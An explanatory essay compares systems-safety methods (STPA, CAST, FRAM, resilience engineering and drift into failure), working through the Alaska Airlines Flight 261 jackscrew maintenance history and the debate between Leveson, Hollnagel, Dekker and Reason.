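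If STPA's main benefit is to direct the search, it matters whether repeated searches give the same results. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics*, had analysts apply STPA and two other systems-based methods on two occasions, then compared each analyst's results over time and against a reference standard. STPA identified the most risks, but its stability and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly.

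That study measured how consistent each analyst was. The closest evidence on whether analysts agree with each other concerns CAST. For *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), researchers trained 30 safety practitioners and had them analyse a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. The participants matched causes to parts of the control structure and classified what had gone wrong with each control or feedback. The researchers then compared ten of the more experienced participants. When one made a judgement, another typically made the same one 57% of the time. The figure for AcciMap was 42%, and the researchers had set 80% as the acceptable level.

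The participants had only an hour for each analysis, and most were new to CAST, so experts might do better. But the researchers gave everyone a finished control structure and a list of causes. Real analysts must produce both, which probably leads to more disagreement. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) warns that the control structure varies with the analyst's perspective and strongly affects the results.

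STPA's developers have been working on this problem. Thomas quotes a user who thought the search for unsafe control actions worked well but the scenario step "feels ad-hoc". He has since given scenarios a formal structure too, and reports that this makes the results more repeatable. SAE J3307, a 2025 industry standard, defines the tasks and expected outputs of an STPA. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes how auditors used the standard to examine a project that was falling short of its sponsors' expectations. They found clear gaps in how the team had carried out STPA.

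Some engineers now use large language models to help with the analysis, but these tools may themselves be unsafe. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. It treats the language model as one of several controllers, alongside the software that checks the model's output, a voting system, a gate that controls what leaves the tool, and the engineer on call. The researchers had built the tool themselves, so outside analysts would need to repeat the work before anyone relied on it.

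## Does the model overlook normal work and gradual change?

Hollnagel and Dekker are more interested in actions that nearly always turn out well than in the actions that could be unsafe, which an analyst using STPA looks for. They complain that the Swiss cheese model starts from holes in the defences, so it explains little about how people normally keep a system running or how a sound defence gradually weakens.

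### Everyday adjustments

People at work rarely have all the time, staff and information that written procedures assume, so they adjust how they work. Hollnagel calls these adjustments performance variability. For example, the track manager at Grayrigg combined two inspections, partly because he was short of staff. Most such adjustments get the work done safely. Hollnagel concludes that successes and failures both come from these adjustments, and that an accident can happen when several combine, even if none is large enough to count as a failure.

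Reason's early research also dealt with normal behaviour, using everyday slips to learn how the mind works. Larouzee and Le Coze retell how a howling cat interrupted him while he was making tea in the early 1970s, and he put a spoonful of cat food into the teapot. He had mixed up two similar routines that he was carrying out at the same time. But he went on to sort errors into types, which can encourage managers to try to eliminate them. Jens Rasmussen, who devised AcciMap, watched skilled people at work and saw errors as part of how they adapt, since they usually recover from them. Larouzee and Le Coze trace both Hollnagel's and Dekker's ideas back to Rasmussen.

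Hollnagel and others built the field of resilience engineering on this view. It studies how organisations keep working through expected and unexpected conditions. In Hollnagel's account, a resilient organisation has four abilities: it can respond to what happens, monitor what might soon become a problem, learn from experience, and anticipate changes further ahead.

Hollnagel's method, FRAM, rests on four principles, which Leveson quotes in *Safety III*. The first is that successes and failures are equivalent, in that they come about in the same way. The second is that adjustments are approximate, because resources are limited. The third is that outcomes can be emergent, meaning that they result from variability in several activities and no single malfunction explains them. The fourth is functional resonance. Variability in two or more activities can cancel out, or it can coincide and grow,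 much as small pushes at the right moments make a swing go higher.

To use FRAM, an analyst lists the activities in a system and describes each by six aspects: input, output, precondition, resource, control and time. The analyst then considers how each output could vary and how that would affect the activities that depend on it.

### Drift into failure

Dekker is concerned with what happens to such adjustments over years. In *Drift into Failure* (2011), he gives five conditions for a gradual slide towards an accident:

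- **Scarcity and competition.** The organisation is short of money or time and has rivals.
- **Small steps.** Each change departs only a little from existing practice, and if nothing bad happens it becomes the new normal.
- **Sensitivity to initial conditions.** A minor early choice, for example in a design, can have large effects much later.
- **Unruly technology.** Equipment behaves in ways its designers did not predict.
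- **A protective structure that contributes.** Regulators and review boards approve the drift when they should stop it.

One of Dekker's main examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83 that crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2002).

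The angle of the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing on the tail, moved the aircraft's nose up or down. A long screw, the jackscrew, moved the stabiliser by turning inside a nut. The nut's threads wore away until they failed, and the pilots lost control. The NTSB attributed the wear to insufficient lubrication. The nut had no backup, and the FAA notes in its accident summary, *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, that the nut's double thread gave no protection against wear.

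Airlines had two main ways of preventing this. Mechanics greased the jackscrew, and at longer intervals they did an "end play check", which measures how loosely the screw fits in the nut. Airlines group such tasks into packages, with A checks the most frequent, then B checks, then C checks. The NTSB reconstructed how Alaska's intervals changed:

| Year | Greasing (flight hours) | End play check (flight hours) | What changed |
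|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 | Starting point |
| 1987 | 500 | 5,000 | Greasing moved to every B check |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 | The airline abolished B checks and moved greasing to every eighth A check; C checks now came every 13 months |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 | A checks went from every 125 hours to every 150 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 | A checks went from every 150 hours to every 200 |
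| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 | Greasing every 8 months; C checks every 15 months |
| After the crash | 650 | 2,000 | The FAA ordered shorter intervals |

The first change made greasing more frequent. The interval then grew in four steps to five times its 1987 length. In 1991 and 1994 the airline did not have to make a decision about grease to lengthen the interval, because the rule was still "every eighth A check" and the A checks had moved further apart. The end play check stayed at every second C check, so it too became less frequent whenever the airline spaced the C checks further apart.

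In 1996 Alaska Airlines' new greasing interval of about 2,550 hours looked cautious because the manufacturer had just lengthened its own recommendation from 600–900 hours to 3,600. But the manufacturer had lengthened the intervals for a whole package of tasks without analysing each one, and nobody had consulted the design engineers. To justify longer gaps between C checks, Alaska gave the FAA the maintenance histories of five aircraft, again without considering the end play check separately. The new interval of 30 months between end play checks matched the manufacturer's calendar limit, but Alaska's aircraft were flying more hours per month than before, so it was well over the manufacturer's other limit of about 7,000 hours.

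The earlier steps may have been less reasonable. The NTSB could not establish what justification, if any, Alaska had offered for lengthening the greasing interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994. In September 1991, after an airline reported a badly worn nut, the manufacturer sent a letter repeating its advice to grease every 600 hours. Its survey of airlines flying the MD-80 (the family that includes the MD-83) had found an average interval of 804 hours. Alaska's maintenance department received the letter when the airline was greasing every 1,200 hours, and three years later the airline extended the interval to 1,600. The Seattle Times, in *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000), found that some carriers still greased every 500 hours.

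Several of Dekker's conditions fit the crash. The single nut was an early design choice with late consequences. The technology was unruly, since in 1967 the manufacturer learned that six nuts were wearing roughly six to seven times as fast as it expected. The regulator also contributed. According to *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002), also in The Seattle Times, the board found that the FAA had repeatedly allowed less frequent greasing and wear checks without good reason. But the finding could also simply mean that the FAA supervised the airline badly. Dekker's fifth condition covers both a regulator that shares everyone's reasonable assumptions and one that neglects its job, and the two problems need different remedies.

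### Greasing a jackscrew in six aspects

The table below is only an illustration of how FRAM describes an activity. The facts come from the NTSB, but the arrangement does not.

| Aspect | Meaning | Greasing the jackscrew | How it varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity | A task card comes due | Every 500 flight hours in 1987, about every 2,550 from 1996 |
| Output | What it produces | Fresh grease in the nut and along the screw | Investigators found no effective grease where the screw and nut met |
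| Precondition | What must be in place first | Open access panels | The openings were so small that a mechanic's hand blocked the view |
| Resource | What it needs or uses | Grease, a grease gun, a brush, light and a platform | In Oakland, a platform in a hangar; in San Francisco, usually a lift truck outdoors in the evening, even in rain |
| Control | What guides it | The task card, and a manual that said to pump until the old grease came out | The mechanic responsible for the last greasing could not remember looking for this; no inspector had to check |
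| Time | How long it takes | About 4.5 person-hours, according to Boeing | About one hour, according to the same mechanic |

Greasing also affects other activities. When greasing was due every 500 hours, the old grease would probably have lasted until the next job if a mechanic did one badly. Longer intervals removed that margin, and rarer end play checks gave the airline fewer chances to notice the wear. The NTSB observed that the rarer checks magnified the danger of the longer greasing intervals, which is close to what Hollnagel means by functional resonance.

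Flight 261 is still a poor example of an accident in which nothing fails. The NTSB reasoned that properly applied grease lasted eight months, because otherwise nuts would have worn out across Alaska's fleet. Only four months had passed since the last scheduled greasing, so at least that job was missed or inadequate. Reason's terms fit this well. A botched job is an active failure, the long intervals are latent conditions, and the end play check is a defence that came too late. The FRAM description also explains why a poor job was so easy to do and so hard to notice.

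### Why the holes move

Reason thought of defences as changing over time, as the moving holes in his 2000 article suggest. In his 1997 book, he explains how production pressure weakens them. An organisation has to produce as well as protect itself, and production brings in the money. After a long spell without accidents, protection starts to look like a cost that managers can cut. They may also use a safety improvement to produce more. Reason's example is the Davy lamp, which was meant to prevent explosions in coal mines but led owners to work seams that had previously been too dangerous.

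That is a theory of drift, published 14 years before Dekker's book, and it answers the criticism that Reason saw organisations as static. It also includes a feedback loop, since the absence of accidents weakens the defences that had prevented them. But the cheese drawing shows none of this, and the theory describes which way the holes move more fully than how they get there. An investigator who knew only that production pressure erodes defences would have no particular reason to discover that "every eighth A check" meant a different interval each time the airline rescheduled its A checks.

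Larouzee and Le Coze, who defend Reason on most points, accept part of this criticism. They say his pathogen metaphor loosely connects what individuals do with what happens to the organisation, and they find Rasmussen's account of people adapting to each other more explicit. In the 2006 Eurocontrol note, Reason and his co-authors go further, conceding that the Swiss cheese model does not fully support the view that an accident can happen without anything failing. That view is Hollnagel's, however, and he was one of the co-authors.

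### Hindsight

Dekker also objects to how investigators reason after an accident. They know the outcome, so warning signs look clearer and decisions look worse than they did at the time.

The last end play check on the Flight 261 aircraft, in September 1997, shows the problem. A mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inches, exactly the maximum allowed, and the plan was to replace the nut. The airline had no replacement in stock, and the paperwork cited an engineering order for a different aircraft model. Three days later another team repeated the check, got 0.033 inches five times and cleared the part. The lead mechanic who crossed out the replacement later said that nobody should have reported a defect, because the first reading was within the limit. He was right by the rules he had, although his decision looks reckless to anyone who knows about the crash. The NTSB discovered only later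 that these measurements could be off by as much as 0.030 inches, and that the airline's home-made tool could produce readings that were too low.

Hopkins agrees that hindsight is a danger when allocating blame, especially in court, where it is easy to conclude that a reasonable person would have acted differently. He thinks it is an advantage for prevention, because it reveals things that the people involved could not have known. The NTSB used hindsight for prevention when it concluded that even the manufacturer's interval of about 7,000 hours between end play checks had been too long, and recommended an interval that would give mechanics at least two chances to catch dangerous wear.

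Hopkins is mostly right, but hindsight can also distort prevention. Once people know which part failed, they may be tempted to fix only that part rather than the process that produced the problem. The NTSB avoided this by asking the FAA to review every critical maintenance interval that had been extended without an engineering justification.

### Leveson against Hollnagel

Leveson agrees with Hollnagel that the Swiss cheese model is too linear, but she is at least as critical of his alternative. Hollnagel calls existing practice Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, and contrasts it with Safety-II, which aims for as many things as possible to go right. In *Safety III*, Leveson replies that Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel writes that existing practice assumes designers can foresee everything that might go wrong, but she says that in 40 years she has never met an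 engineer who believed this. She adds that engineers outside simple workplaces expect operators to depart from procedures when necessary, and try to design systems that stay safe when they do. This is one expert's testimony, but she has worked in many industries, and she says Hollnagel gives almost no citations for his description.

Leveson also considers "goes right" too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while poisoning its neighbours. An operator can do something dangerous for years without an accident because the other conditions needed to cause one have not yet occurred.

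Flight 261 supports Leveson here. Alaska and the FAA apparently treated the lack of recorded trouble with jackscrews as a good enough reason to check them less often, which is a bad way to learn from what goes right. But Hollnagel can answer that he wants people to study how the work gets done as well as how it turns out. Anyone who had watched mechanics grease a jackscrew in San Francisco would have learned something that was not in the maintenance records. After the crash, NTSB investigators watched mechanics from two other operators and found many differences in method, some of which left parts of the screw without enough grease.

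It is unclear how much of Safety-I Hollnagel wants to keep. According to Leveson, his 2014 book ends by recommending that organisations keep Safety-I and add Safety-II. But she also quotes his 2018 book as saying that efforts to prevent things going wrong should "be replaced by" efforts to ensure that everything goes well. The first position is much easier to defend, because the greasing schedule needed someone to ask the Safety-I question of what would happen if a mechanic did the job badly.

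Leveson objects to FRAM mainly because it closely resembles SADT, a diagramming technique from the 1960s, and because she has seen no method for analysing a finished diagram. She also argues that everyday adjustments cannot explain a corroded tank or a leak of brake fluid. She concludes that FRAM is linear too. Hollnagel had already described STAMP as "composite linear", which she calls "completely wrong". Since each uses "linear" to criticise the other's model, the word does little to distinguish the two.

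Leveson admits that she has no experience with FRAM. She relied on Hollnagel's two books about Safety-II, not his 2012 book about the method, which sets out the steps of an analysis and allows for technical functions as well as human ones. She also says she found no published example of FRAM applied to a complex real system, although Rogier Woltjer and Hollnagel had published a FRAM analysis of Flight 261 in 2007. Her point about physical causes is stronger, because a FRAM diagram can show that poor greasing affects the nut, but an engineer still has to work out how fast the metal wears.

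### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Woltjer and Hollnagel analysed Flight 261 seven years after the crash, and Dekker also wrote about it knowing the outcome. Drift is hard to use as a warning because its definition includes the eventual failure. Organisations change their practices in small steps all the time, and many of those changes are harmless or sensible. A maintenance interval that has grown fivefold might be a sign of drift, or the old interval might have been needlessly short. To test the idea fairly, researchers would name the organisations they believe are drifting and then see whether those organisations have more accidents than similar ones.

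In this case, some simple arithmetic would have helped. The recheck in September 1997 gave a reading of 0.033 inches, which left 0.007 before the limit. The manufacturer expected a nut to wear by about 0.001 inches every 1,000 flight hours:

0.007 ÷ 0.001 × 1,000 = 7,000 flight hours

At 0.0013 inches per 1,000 flight hours, the average rate in the manufacturer's 1991 survey of MD-80 operators, the nut would have reached its wear limit in about 5,400 hours. Alaska's next check was about 9,550 hours away, so even with normal wear and an accurate reading, the nut would have passed its limit before anyone measured it again. With the interval of about 6,400 hours that Alaska used before 1996, the same reading would have been acceptable at the expected rate of wear.

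Exceeding the limit would not by itself have caused a crash, since the threads could wear to about twice that point before they began to give way. But someone could have made the calculation without hindsight, and the inspector at the first check came close. He later asked how much further the nut had to go before it was out of limits, "especially if you got another two years" until the next check. A FRAM analysis in 1996 might have prompted someone to make the calculation, because it would have linked the wear limit to the interval between checks. The airline would also have needed to track wear on each aircraft, which resilience engineers call monitoring. Until July 2000, airlines did not have to record end play measurements that were within the limits.
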